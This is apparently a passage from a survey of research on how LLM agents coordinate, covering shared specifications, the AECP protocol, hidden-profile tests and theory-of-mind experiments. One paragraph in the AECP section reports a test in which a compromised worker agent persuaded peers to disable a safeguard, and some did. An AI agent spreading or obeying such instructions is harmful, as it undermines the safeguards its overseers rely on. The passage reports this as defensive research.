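*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured what happens when shared definitions lose detail. Each of the 51 programming tasks in the experiment was to write a class, which is a group of functions that work on the same stored data. Either one agent wrote the whole class, or two agents wrote alternate functions without communicating and a program combined their work. To make disagreement likely, the system prompt told one of the two agents always to store data as lists and the other to use dictionaries, which look items up by a label. Code written for lists usually fails with dictionaries, and vice versa.

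The agents received descriptions at four levels of detail. The most detailed named the data structure, for example by telling the agent to add a job to "the job_listings list". The vaguer ones contained phrases like "Publish positions". The table shows the average share of tests that the finished code passed when the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
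|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions that name no data structure | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the functions' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

More detail helped so much that two agents with full descriptions did slightly better than one agent with only names and inputs. But it helped the single agent about as much, so the gap between one agent and two stayed at roughly 30 points at every level of detail. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap ranged from 26 to 39 points.

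Part of the gap comes from the design, because the single agent could also see the code that sets up the class's data, and the pair could not. In a follow-up on 50 tasks, Chacón Sartori showed this code to everyone and told the pair to preserve it. The gap shrank to 15.7 points. He concludes that the remaining gap comes from working independently and not from the opposing instructions. That seems too strong, since the two agents in the follow-up still had those instructions. An agent told in its system prompt to use lists may do so even though it understands that the shared code uses a dictionary. The experiment shows that a definition can fail to overcome a conflicting instruction, which is common enough in practice, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be for two agents without conflicting instructions.

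Chacón Sartori also tested whether pointing out conflicts helps. The two agents wrote their code from names and inputs alone. A program then compared the two pieces and listed places where their data structures clashed, and another agent had to merge the pieces.

| What the merging agent received | Without a list of conflicts | With a list of conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only names and inputs | 52.7% | 52.7% |
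| Full descriptions | 88.9% | 82.3% |

Knowing that two pieces of code disagree doesn't help an agent much if it can't tell which is right. The full description showed which was right and raised the result to 88.3%, the same as a single agent's. The merging agent may have achieved this by largely rewriting the class. If so, the description helped one agent do the job properly but did little to coordinate the other two.

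The program that looked for conflicts raised false alarms and missed real failures. When the agents had full descriptions, it flagged 23 tasks, but in 13 of them the combined code still passed at least half its tests. Different ways of storing data can be compatible, just as different readings of "ship" are compatible when the parcel leaves early. Across all levels of detail, the program missed 46 of the 124 failures. For instance, it couldn't detect that two agents had both used dictionaries but labeled the same item differently.

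### Agreements that software enforces

A written agreement has little effect if nobody rereads it or checks the work against it. In *AECP*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) give both jobs to the harness, the software around a language model that carries out its actions and returns the results. Under their Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP), coding agents communicate only through two kinds of structured record, one for findings and one for agreements, and can't send each other messages. The harness acts on both kinds of record.

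A lead agent divides the project into modules, each with one owner, and records which modules depend on which. Several worker agents then build the modules in parallel in a shared workspace.

When a worker discovers something useful, it records the finding with the code it concerns. For example, it might note that a function for looking up a user returns nothing if the user doesn't exist. The harness stores the finding and shows it to another worker when that worker opens the same code. It shows at most five findings at a time and cuts each to 280 characters. If workers sent each other messages instead, the second worker might have read about the function an hour earlier and would have to remember it at the right moment.

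A worker can attach a small test to a finding. The harness runs the test before it accepts the finding, and again if another worker disputes it. In one set of runs, tests refuted 14% of the findings that workers tried to publish. A language model that reviewed the runs judged that recipients used 36% of the findings they received, which works out to about 45% of the tested findings and 15% of the untested ones. The label "tested" may have made workers more willing to rely on a finding, or findings that are easy to test may be more useful.

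To make an agreement, a worker writes a contract that lists the functions its module will offer to others, with their names, inputs and return values. The harness turns the contract into placeholder code with the right names and inputs but no behaviour, so other workers can start building on the module before it exists. When the owner submits the real module, a program compares it with the contract without running the code. Each comparison ends in a pass, a fail or, if the text of the code isn't enough to decide, an abstention. For example, if a contract specifies that a class will have a list called "errors" and the code has only "_problems", the comparison fails. The harness then rejects the module, and its owner must repair the code or revise the contract. The harness rejected 16% of submissions in the same set of runs.

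Workers also register which parts of each contract they rely on. If one of those parts changes, the harness won't let them finish until they have read the new contract and registered again. Unlike a version number check when an agent writes, this also covers agents that only read. It guarantees that the worker opens the new text, but doesn't ensure that the worker understands the change or adapts its code.

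Xue and colleagues compared AECP with three other arrangements on projects that agents had to build from a written description, using five models and three benchmarks. On average, AECP passed 52.1% of the hidden tests and a single agent passed 47.1%. AECP scored 28.2% higher than a team with the same plan and workspace whose members exchanged free messages, which implies that this team scored about 41% (52.1 ÷ 1.282), worse than a single agent. A team with separate workspaces and a manager who combined the results did better, at about 48%. Much of AECP's advantage over the free-message team therefore came from undoing the harm that teamwork had caused.

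AECP used 46% more tokens on average than a single agent, and its gain varied with the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, AECP scored 70% to the single agent's 71% on one benchmark and 68% to 65% on another, and both differences are within the variation between runs. With Claude Sonnet 5, AECP raised the score on the first benchmark from 55% to 66%.

In a single run with Claude Opus 4.6, an agent working alone had the best score on the 26 easiest tasks and used the least time and the fewest tokens. It also scored slightly higher than AECP on medium tasks, and AECP had the best score only on the hard ones. When the leading agent could choose the team size, it assigned one worker to 39 of 104 tasks. Those tasks took 46% less time than with three workers and scored the same.

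The experiment doesn't show whether findings or contracts produced the higher scores. Xue and colleagues added the two mechanisms one at a time, but they report only the effect on token usage. Adding a shared workspace and shared findings to the team with a manager reduced usage from 12.31 to 9.17 million tokens, and adding contracts reduced it to 7.96 million. The first reduction can't be attributed to the findings alone, because the workers gained the shared workspace in the same step.

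Removing free messages also blocked one way for a bad instruction to spread. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues had one worker try to pass on a harmful change, such as disabling a safeguard, by claiming the modules needed it to be compatible. With free messages, the instruction reached other workers in 19 cases, and in eight a worker put the change into its code. Under AECP, the instruction never reached another worker, but the compromised worker had tried to spread it through messages, which AECP doesn't have. Nobody tested what happens if the worker writes the instruction into a finding, which the harness would then show to other workers as they open the relevant code. The researchers warn against treating AECP as a defence against instructions hidden in records or shared code.

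### What a program can check

AECP's program compares the names and order of a function's inputs but not their default values. In CooperBench's Jinja task, the agents disagreed about one such default, whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, and the program would have passed code with either default. It also wouldn't have caught the CooperBench agent that promised a check inside a function and never wrote it, because the function would still have had the right name and inputs.

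Running the code can reveal more. A test that groups users from "CA" and "ca" and counts the cities would have exposed the wrong default. But someone has to decide the correct count. If the agent that misunderstood the default had also written the test, it would have expected two cities, and its faulty code would have passed. An automatic check compares the work with one recorded interpretation, so it is only as reliable as that interpretation. This is a reason to have whoever asked for the feature write the test, or at least an agent that didn't build the feature.

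A check can also leave some cases undecided. The shop could use AECP's three outcomes for its deliveries. A delivery to the customer's own door by Friday would pass, and a parcel still in transit at midnight would fail. Anything else on the tracking page, including "left with neighbour", would count as undecided, so nobody would have to foresee every odd case when writing the definition.

The shop would still need a rule for undecided cases. AECP accepts a module if no comparison fails, and leaves abstentions to the workers' own tests. Under the same rule, the shop would close the order while the parcel sat in the neighbour's hall. Keeping the order open until the customer confirmed receipt would catch this problem, but it would also bother many customers whose parcels had arrived safely. Asking for confirmation may be worthwhile for a birthday present but not for printer paper.

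## Does shared context improve coordination in controlled tests?

To test the weak claim for shared-context layers, researchers need a way to measure how far agents' interpretations differ. They can compare the agents' stated beliefs, ask each agent to predict what another will do, or check whether the agents' actions fit together.

### Measuring agreement

Stated beliefs are the easiest to compare, but the share of cases on which two agents agree can be misleading. Suppose the shop has two agents that sort customers' messages. Each marks 90 of the same 100 messages "not urgent", and they give the same label to 90 of the 100.

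| | B: not urgent | B: urgent |
|---|---|---|
| A: not urgent | 85 | 5 |
| A: urgent | 5 | 5 |

Agreement on 90% sounds high. But suppose both agents ignored the messages and picked "not urgent" at random 90% of the time. They would both say "not urgent" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of messages and both say "urgent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

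κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for as much agreement as chance would produce. The shop's agents score below 0.5. The shop most needs to get urgent messages right, but the agents agree on only five of the 15 messages that at least one of them considers urgent.

The same thing happens with real data. In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 judged the agents' runs. They agreed on 95.5% of Codex 5.5's runs and 79.1% of the other six agents' runs. Yet kappa was 0.197 lower for Codex 5.5, because both judges usually called its runs "clean" and agreed less well on the rare exceptions.

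Agents can have a high kappa and still be wrong. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports that agents pick up missing information from their peers, but that the exchange can also weaken their existing reasoning. If agreement rises after a discussion, someone still has to check that the answers are correct. Kappa also doesn't measure what the agents would do about a message. Two agents could mark a complaint "urgent" when one means to refund the customer and the other means to telephone her.

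Asking an agent to predict its partner's next action tests whether it understands how the partner reads the situation. But two copies of the same model might predict each other well just by working out what they would do themselves. As in the false-belief test, a correct prediction is stronger evidence of this understanding when the partner has different information.

The shop ultimately cares whether joint actions fit together. However, this measure also depends on the agents' skill and luck, and it misses any difference in interpretation that happens to do no harm. Researchers can learn more by also counting duplicated work and time spent waiting.

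### Two agents in a simulated house

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used both predictions and joint results. They ran pairs of agents on 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. One agent controlled a simulated robot and the other a simulated human, and both used the same language model. The agents knew the layout of the house but had to find the objects, and each saw only what was in its own field of view. Only the simulated human could clean, fill and pour things and switch them on or off. The agents never exchanged messages.

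The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

- Partner's state: while the agents are in the same room, each receives a description of what the other is visibly doing, such as picking up an apple.
- Object knowledge: when the agents are in the same room, the software updates both of their records, so that each has the current position and state of every object that either has seen. The update doesn't show which agent the information came from.
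- Prediction: before choosing an action, an agent has to state what it expects its partner to do next.

They tested every combination with four models, for a total of 32 runs. The exchange of object knowledge is close to a pure shared-context layer, since it delivers facts without error or delay and leaves the agents to work out what follows from them. The table shows how many tasks the pairs completed without the prediction step, and the average number of simulated time steps they took.

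| Help given | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9%, 4,214 | 76.0%, 3,056 | 80.4%, 4,118 | 82.3%, 3,857 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3%, 4,914 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 82.2%, 2,951 |
| Partner's state | 58.8%, 4,022 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 83.6%, 3,112 |
| Both | 62.3%, 3,781 | 77.5%, 3,095 | 81.1%, 2,911 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

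Object knowledge alone cut the number of steps by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek but hardly changed their success rates. Those agents spent less time looking for things their partner had already found. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with the same information. It took longer, and its success rate fell by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error of a difference between two such runs.

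Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the small model couldn't tell why its record had changed. If a cup that was on the table now appears in the kitchen, a stronger model may infer that its partner is already dealing with the cups. A weaker model just has more objects to consider, so it replans more often and repeats work. The results fit this explanation, because the small model did best when it received both the object knowledge and the partner's state. But nobody tested this explanation directly, for example by labeling each change with the name of the agent that made it. The researchers recommend such labels as an easy improvement for real systems.

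Seeing the partner's state mainly reduced wasted work. The share of actions that moved things unnecessarily fell for all four models, for example from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. Success rates changed by about two percentage points at most. Gemini and DeepSeek were only slightly faster with both kinds of help than with one.

The order of the work helps explain why shared context saved time but didn't lead to many more completed tasks. The robot usually finished its share before the human did, probably because someone has to move a dish before the human can wash it. A task lasts until the slower agent is done, and shared context mostly shortened the time the human spent working alone.

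In a further test, run only with the two Llama models, the researchers gave both agents complete and current information about every object in the house. Tasks took 43% less time than with no help, but the agents still duplicated each other's work, and about 94% of the unnecessary work remained for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one.

### The cost of stating a prediction

Making the agents predict each other lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The table shows the change in percentage points.

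| Other help given | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.9 | −3.1 | −4.4 | −7.1 |
| Object knowledge | +1.9 | −4.8 | −4.1 | −6.6 |
| Partner's state | −2.2 | −3.7 | −2.1 | −5.2 |
| Both | −5.1 | −4.7 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

Some of these changes, including the single increase, are small enough to be noise. But if prediction made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur about once in 2,000 experiments.

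Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents committed too early. An agent that predicts its partner will fetch the cup may treat the cup as dealt with, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. This explanation fits the finding that unnecessary work fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, since agents that leave tasks to each other rarely duplicate each other's work. But the prediction step also made the prompt longer and added a list of everything the partner could do, and the experiment can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the prediction itself.

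The predictions were also poor. A lenient rule counted a prediction as correct if it matched either the partner's current action or its next one. The best model named the right type of action about 56% of the time under this rule, but an agent that has just read that its partner is walking down the hallway can satisfy the rule by answering "walking", without anticipating anything. Under a strict rule that accepted only the next action, the best model's highest results were about 35% for the robot and 33% for the human. Even with complete information about the house, the larger Llama model named the next type of action correctly less than half the time.

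Agents that had to predict also mentioned their partner in 55% to 100% of their planning steps, compared with 10% to 53% otherwise. But they completed fewer tasks, so frequent mentions of a partner are weak evidence of coordination. The test covered only one way of modelling a partner, stating a guess before every move, so the result doesn't count against modelling in general.

The experiment separates information about the world, information about the partner, and an explicit attempt to predict the partner, which many studies supply together. It has several limits:

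- The researchers ran each combination only once. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of a success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 points.
- The exchange of object knowledge was perfect and instantaneous, so a real layer would probably help less. For the same reason, lost or garbled messages can't explain the harm to the small model.
- A language model played the human, so the results may not carry over to people.
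- Agents that saw their partner's state also received whatever the partner could see at that moment, so shared perception may account for part of the effect.

### Knowing who else has the information

In the household experiment, agents with more help had more information. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave models the same information in both conditions and changed only whether the models knew that another player had it too. This tests the difference between shared and common knowledge in practice.

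Their test is a game based on the rules of *Dixit*. Each player holds several picture cards. One player, the storyteller, secretly chooses a card and gives a clue to it. The others each add one of their cards that might fit the clue, then vote on which card is the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them guess correctly, so a good clue is one that only some players understand.

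Most models gave clues that made their card too easy to guess. For a card showing a dragon with several heads, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". In ordinary games among seven models, all the other players guessed the card between 52% and 76% of the time, depending on which model was the storyteller.

For the main comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same short stories, while a third player, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not. In one version, the prompt for the first two models identified which other player had the stories. In the other version it didn't, but they might have inferred this from the last three rounds, which they could remember.

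| | GPT-5, told | GPT-5, not told | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues that refer to a story | 93% | 20% | 96% | 83% |
| Reasoning shows awareness that another player knows the stories | 91% | 10% | 96% | 5% |
| Average points as storyteller | 4.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

GPT-5 rarely used the stories unless it was told that someone would recognise them. Gemini used them whether or not it was told this, and scored at least as well when it wasn't. Its reasoning almost never mentioned that the other player might know the stories. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without any reasoning about why they were useful. A good joint result therefore doesn't prove that the agents understand what they have in common.

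The two prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt that identified the other player also suggested referring to the stories in clues so that only that player would understand. The other prompt described the stories as niche and warned that the other players might not know them. GPT-5 may simply have followed the suggestion it received. A cleaner test would tell the models only who knows the stories and let them decide how to use that information. The measure of awareness is also uncertain, because GPT-5's developer provides only a summary of its reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

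Awareness scores were low in the uninformed games. A player's correct guess at a clue that depends on a story is evidence that the player has read the story. People build common ground from evidence like this, but the models showed little sign of drawing the inference. A shared log could record who has read each entry, so that agents wouldn't have to infer it.

Even that might not be enough. In other games, two copies of one model knew that they shared the stories and played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the stronger models, clues that everyone guessed became 30% to 50% less common. But the models still misjudged how their opponents would read their clues. Many clues that referred to a story also described the card so plainly that the opponents could find it.

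### Facts that only one agent has

The software in these experiments delivered the shared information automatically, but in many systems an agent has to notice that something it knows would matter to the others and then tell them. Psychologists study this problem in people using hidden-profile tests, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Each group member receives some facts that everyone has and others that nobody else has. The common facts favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the rest. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many such studies, in which groups talked much more about the facts they all had than about those only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts from the start.

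Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact:

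- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together, these four facts suggest that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is unsafe, so the group should take the driveway up to North Hill. None of them means much alone. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

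Across 15 models, agents that discussed the tasks in groups were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67% in groups and 98% as a single agent with all the facts. The researchers also tested people on three of the tasks, and they scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% and 73.3% on the same tasks. People had more trouble with the reasoning than GPT-4.1 did, but their accuracy fell less when they had to pool the facts through discussion.

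Because the same models can solve the tasks when they have all the facts, the design separates failures to exchange facts from failures to reason about them. Part of the gap between results with all the facts and results with only some is built in, because most of the tasks came from an automatic process that kept a task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and rarely solved it with some of them. The test therefore measures how much of that gap a discussion can close.

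Li and colleagues then changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out where it went wrong.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises what the others have said after each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| The software discloses every agent's facts in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

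The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that nobody mentioned them. Weaker groups tended to settle early on the option supported by the facts they all had. Asking the agents for reasons to doubt that option helped a lot, even though they still had no hint that their information differed. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything helped less, raising their score only to 46.7% on the three tasks that people also tried.

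These results favour a layer that records what each agent observes over one that relies on agents to choose what to report. But each agent in these tests had only about eight short facts, so sharing all of them was easy. An agent doing real work may have read thousands of lines, most of them irrelevant.

### Larger documents and newer models

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on decisions based on contracts, company accounts, medical papers and software. For each decision, they identified a set of facts that together support the right answer, but no longer do if any one is left out. They then compared three arrangements: one model with all the facts, several agents with one fact each, and the same agents with documents containing their facts. In both team arrangements, a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time and made the decision.

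On average, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the documents. The design therefore separates the effect of having to communicate from the effect of having to find what to communicate, which were similar in size here.

The 22.9-point gap is less than half of HiddenBench's gap of about 50 points. In HiddenBench, the common facts point to a wrong answer, no coordinator asks questions, and the models are generally older, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which may make the single model look slightly better than it is.

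The coordinator's questions caused some of the failures. On 59 financial problems, the researchers compared the coordinator with an arrangement in which every agent spoke in turn. The success rate was 17.8 points higher with turn-taking when each agent had one fact, and 31.4 points higher when one agent had most of the facts. That agent nearly always got to speak, but the coordinator asked it a narrow question, and its answer left out the rest of what it knew. The extra loss from concentrating the facts in one agent shrank when the researchers added a list of topics to the question and asked the agent to report on each.

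Giving agents more text can also make a team perform worse. In a test on 44 tax problems, the agents all answered at once, and some of them held none of the necessary facts. When the researchers gave those agents documents to read, the team's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%, even though the agents with the facts received the same input as before. The researchers then deleted the messages from the agents without facts from the finished conversations and had the model decide again. Success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%, so the original conversations had contained what the model needed, but it decided worse when the other messages were included. The test doesn't show whether those messages did harm by contradicting the facts or just by adding length.

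The facts a group keeps in its memory can tilt a decision even when all of them are true. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds that neither keeping the rarest facts nor keeping the most relevant ones is safe. Decisions depended on how the evidence kept in memory was balanced between the options and on how the reader weighed who had said what. The paper also advises against presenting the number of agents that stated a fact as evidence for it when their sources aren't independent. In the refuge example, all four agents could report the mudslide, but they would be repeating the same briefing.

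### Passing on observations or conclusions

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) examines what an agent should pass on. In its example, one agent knows which of two equally likely connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both report a 50% chance of a match, although together they have enough information to tell whether the types match.

A larger version of the task had 60 combinations of orders and products. When the researchers combined the agents' probabilities by a rule that is ideal for independent evidence, the answer was right in 44 cases. When they gave the agents' underlying specifications to a language model instead, the answer was right in all 60. Two of the three models had given exactly the correct probabilities, so their errors came entirely from passing on conclusions instead of observations. However, the specifications had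 fixed meanings, so these agents could not have disagreed about what a word meant, as the shop's agents did about "ship".

Choosing which observations to send is difficult when an agent doesn't know what the other needs. In another task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and they could pass on only 64 tokens. When the agent with the manual sent whatever entries fitted, the answer was right in 74 of 100 cases. When the other agent first asked for the entry matching its code, the answer was right in all 100. Asking was unnecessary when the software compressed the whole manual enough to fit. Some models also failed to ask properly. A smaller model called Gemma left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

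Delivering all the information doesn't guarantee that the recipient will use it correctly. A model with 27 billion parameters received the full text of a compressed manual of 1,024 entries but gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it could reason at greater length, and also when it received only the entry it had asked for. Chu and Shen check whether the necessary fact arrived and then compare the recipient with one that has all the evidence, so they can distinguish missing information from information that the recipient failed to use.

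The benchmarks differ on whether agents fail mainly at sharing information or at combining it. In HiddenBench, agents solved nearly every task once the software had disclosed the facts. *Silo-Bench* (2026), which covers 1,620 experiments, reports that agents exchanged information readily but consistently failed to combine it. On complex tasks, they did worse when one of them emerged as a leader. The benchmarks use different tasks, so both results could be right. A layer that makes agents disclose more would address the failure in HiddenBench, but in a system like those in Silo-Bench it might only give agents more to read without helping them combine it.

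## Do agents also need to model what others believe?

To predict what the warehouse will do, the customer-service agent has to consider when the warehouse last read the shop's log and how it understood the entries, even if they are correct. Software can record each visit to the log but not what the warehouse took "ship" to mean, so the agent has to infer that.

Such inferences require theory of mind, and the evidence on whether agents need more of it is mixed. Coding agents often failed because they acted as if a partner were not doing what it had clearly said it would do. But in a simulated house, making agents predict each other usually lowered their success.

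### The director task

People don't always use what they know about another person's viewpoint either. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation* (2000), the psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues had two people sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and one of them, the director, told the other which objects to move. Some compartments were closed on the director's side, so only the other person could see into them. Suppose there are three candles and the smallest is in one of these compartments. If the director asks for "the small candle", she must mean the middle-sized one, which is the smaller of the two she can see.

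The participants knew which compartments the director couldn't see into, so they could have ruled out the candle that only they could see. Even so, they often looked at it first, and some reached for it. That candle also fits the word "small" best, which may explain part of the mistake. Keysar argues that people start from their own viewpoint and then correct for the other person's, which takes effort and sometimes fails.

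Similarly, an agent with a log of who has read what can check what its partner has seen, but it still has to use that information when it interprets a message or decides what to do.

### Written beliefs about partners

The most direct remedy is to make agents write down what they believe about the situation and each other. In an early example, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (2023), Huao Li and colleagues tested teams of LLM agents in a text game about defusing bombs. Each agent's prompt included a written belief state, which the agent updated during the game. The researchers reported that this improved the teams' performance and the agents' inferences about each other.

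Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, added such beliefs to a system that already had a shared record. Three agents supplied a simulated city with food, medicine and security, and a district's health fell when it ran short of any of them. An agent's turn went as follows:

1. It read the shared memory, which contained the other agents' messages.
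2. In a private field, it wrote what it expected the others to plan and do.
3. It posted a message to the shared memory and then moved or delivered supplies.

In some runs the agents skipped the second step, and in others they also wrote down their beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions. Every version had the shared memory, so the experiment shows what beliefs about partners add to it. The effect varied between the five models. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without the extra step, so it may have had little room to improve. Weaker models often made false predictions and coordinated badly as a result, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only beliefs about the others. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

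An agent that never checks a written belief will keep acting on it, even if it was wrong from the start. In Hypothetical Minds, a method that Cross, Xiang and colleagues published in 2025, the agent writes several hypotheses about its partner's strategy, uses each to predict what the partner will do, and gives more weight to those that predict correctly. It then plans around the best one.

The shop's customer-service agent could do this by comparing two hypotheses, that the warehouse dispatches parcels on the date in the log or that it dispatches them two days earlier. If a parcel due on Friday leaves on Friday, the first hypothesis becomes more likely. The method needs several orders, though, and the dispatch date of each must help distinguish the hypotheses. A parcel that leaves on Wednesday because the warehouse has a quiet day would count in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

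### Beliefs about beliefs

A partner may also be trying to predict the agent. Researchers describe this with orders of theory of mind, which count how many layers of "I think that you think" an agent works through. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, define the first three as follows:

- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and chooses the action that looks best in the current situation.
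- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis, and chooses the best response.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1, and so assumes that the partner is predicting an order-0 agent.

In general, an agent of order k predicts the action b that a partner of order k − 1 would take in situation s. The agent then chooses the action a that maximizes Q(s, b, a), the total reward the pair can expect.

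Suppose two warehouse robots arrive at the same time at opposite ends of an aisle that is wide enough for only one. An order-0 robot sees an empty aisle and goes. An order-1 robot expects the other to go, so it waits. An order-2 robot expects the other to wait, so it goes.

| | Order 0 (goes) | Order 1 (waits) | Order 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 0 (goes)** | Collide | Pass | Collide |
| **Order 1 (waits)** | Pass | Both wait | Pass |
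| **Order 2 (goes)** | Collide | Pass | Collide |

The robots get through only when their orders are one apart, which Mu and colleagues call matched orders. Two robots of the same order fail because each is wrong about how the other reasons. Two order-2 robots think further ahead than an order-0 robot paired with an order-1 robot, but they still collide.

Mu and colleagues tested such pairs on four tasks, with agents that ran on Llama 3.3 70B and could not message each other. In the simplest, a choice game, two agents each picked one of two options in each of 15 rounds and earned five points whenever their picks differed. The researchers ran it twice, once with agents that remembered only the last round and once with agents that had a count of all their partner's choices. The other tasks were crossing a grid without blocking each other, doing the same on a narrower grid, and cooking and delivering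 soup in a small kitchen. The table shows the range of averages over 30 runs for each pair.

| Task | Orders one apart | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice game, last round remembered (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choice game, all rounds counted (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| Grid (steps, limit 30) | 6 | 23–30 |
| Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | 7–8 | 30 |
| Soup (steps, limit 100) | 44–51 | 84–100 |

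An agent usually can't choose its partner's order, so the researchers built an adaptive agent that estimates it. The agent simulates three partners, one of each order, and has each predict the real partner's next action. It acts on the prediction of the simulated partner with the best record, then updates the records when it sees what the real partner did. In one game of the soup task, the agent learned nothing for four steps because the two agents weren't yet in each other's way. At the fifth step, both approached the pot. An order-0 partner tried to move into the same space, whereas an order-1 partner stayed where it was, so the agent changed its estimate after that one step.

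The adaptive agent scored at least 70 of 75 points in the choice game with every partner of a fixed order. But two copies of the version that always uses the imagined partner with the best record scored 0 together, presumably because both kept adjusting at the same time. Two copies of a version that picks an imagined partner at random, favouring those with better records, scored between 64 and 68. The randomness kept them from always adjusting at the same time.

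These tasks suit the method because they are symmetrical and have few good solutions. In a three-option version of the choice game, where two actions fit any choice the partner makes, the mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and the matched pairs 47 to 74. The researchers also made the model's choices more random in this test, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the third option. In the warehouse, a rule that the loaded robot goes first would make the robots' orders irrelevant whenever only one was loaded.

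### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

All of these methods assume that an agent will act on its predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) show in *Position* that an agent can fail to do so. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the total reward the agent could have earned against this partner over all rounds, minus the total it did earn.

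The first test was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Each win scored +1 and each loss scored -1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper, while picking moves at random gives a regret of 1 per round. In separate prompts, the models predicted the opponent's next move.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
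|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Simple program that counts past moves | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly every move but played little better than chance. The models are old, and newer ones may well win this game easily. The result still shows why testing an agent only with questions about beliefs can overstate how well it will coordinate. Riemer and colleagues argue that such tests make more sense for people, because we assume that people act on their predictions. The director task suggests that people don't always do so either.

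The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this difference the knowing-doing gap. It also describes evidence that models' ability to track beliefs can be fragile. When researchers searched for stories in which beliefs were especially hard to track, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B did only slightly better than chance on them.

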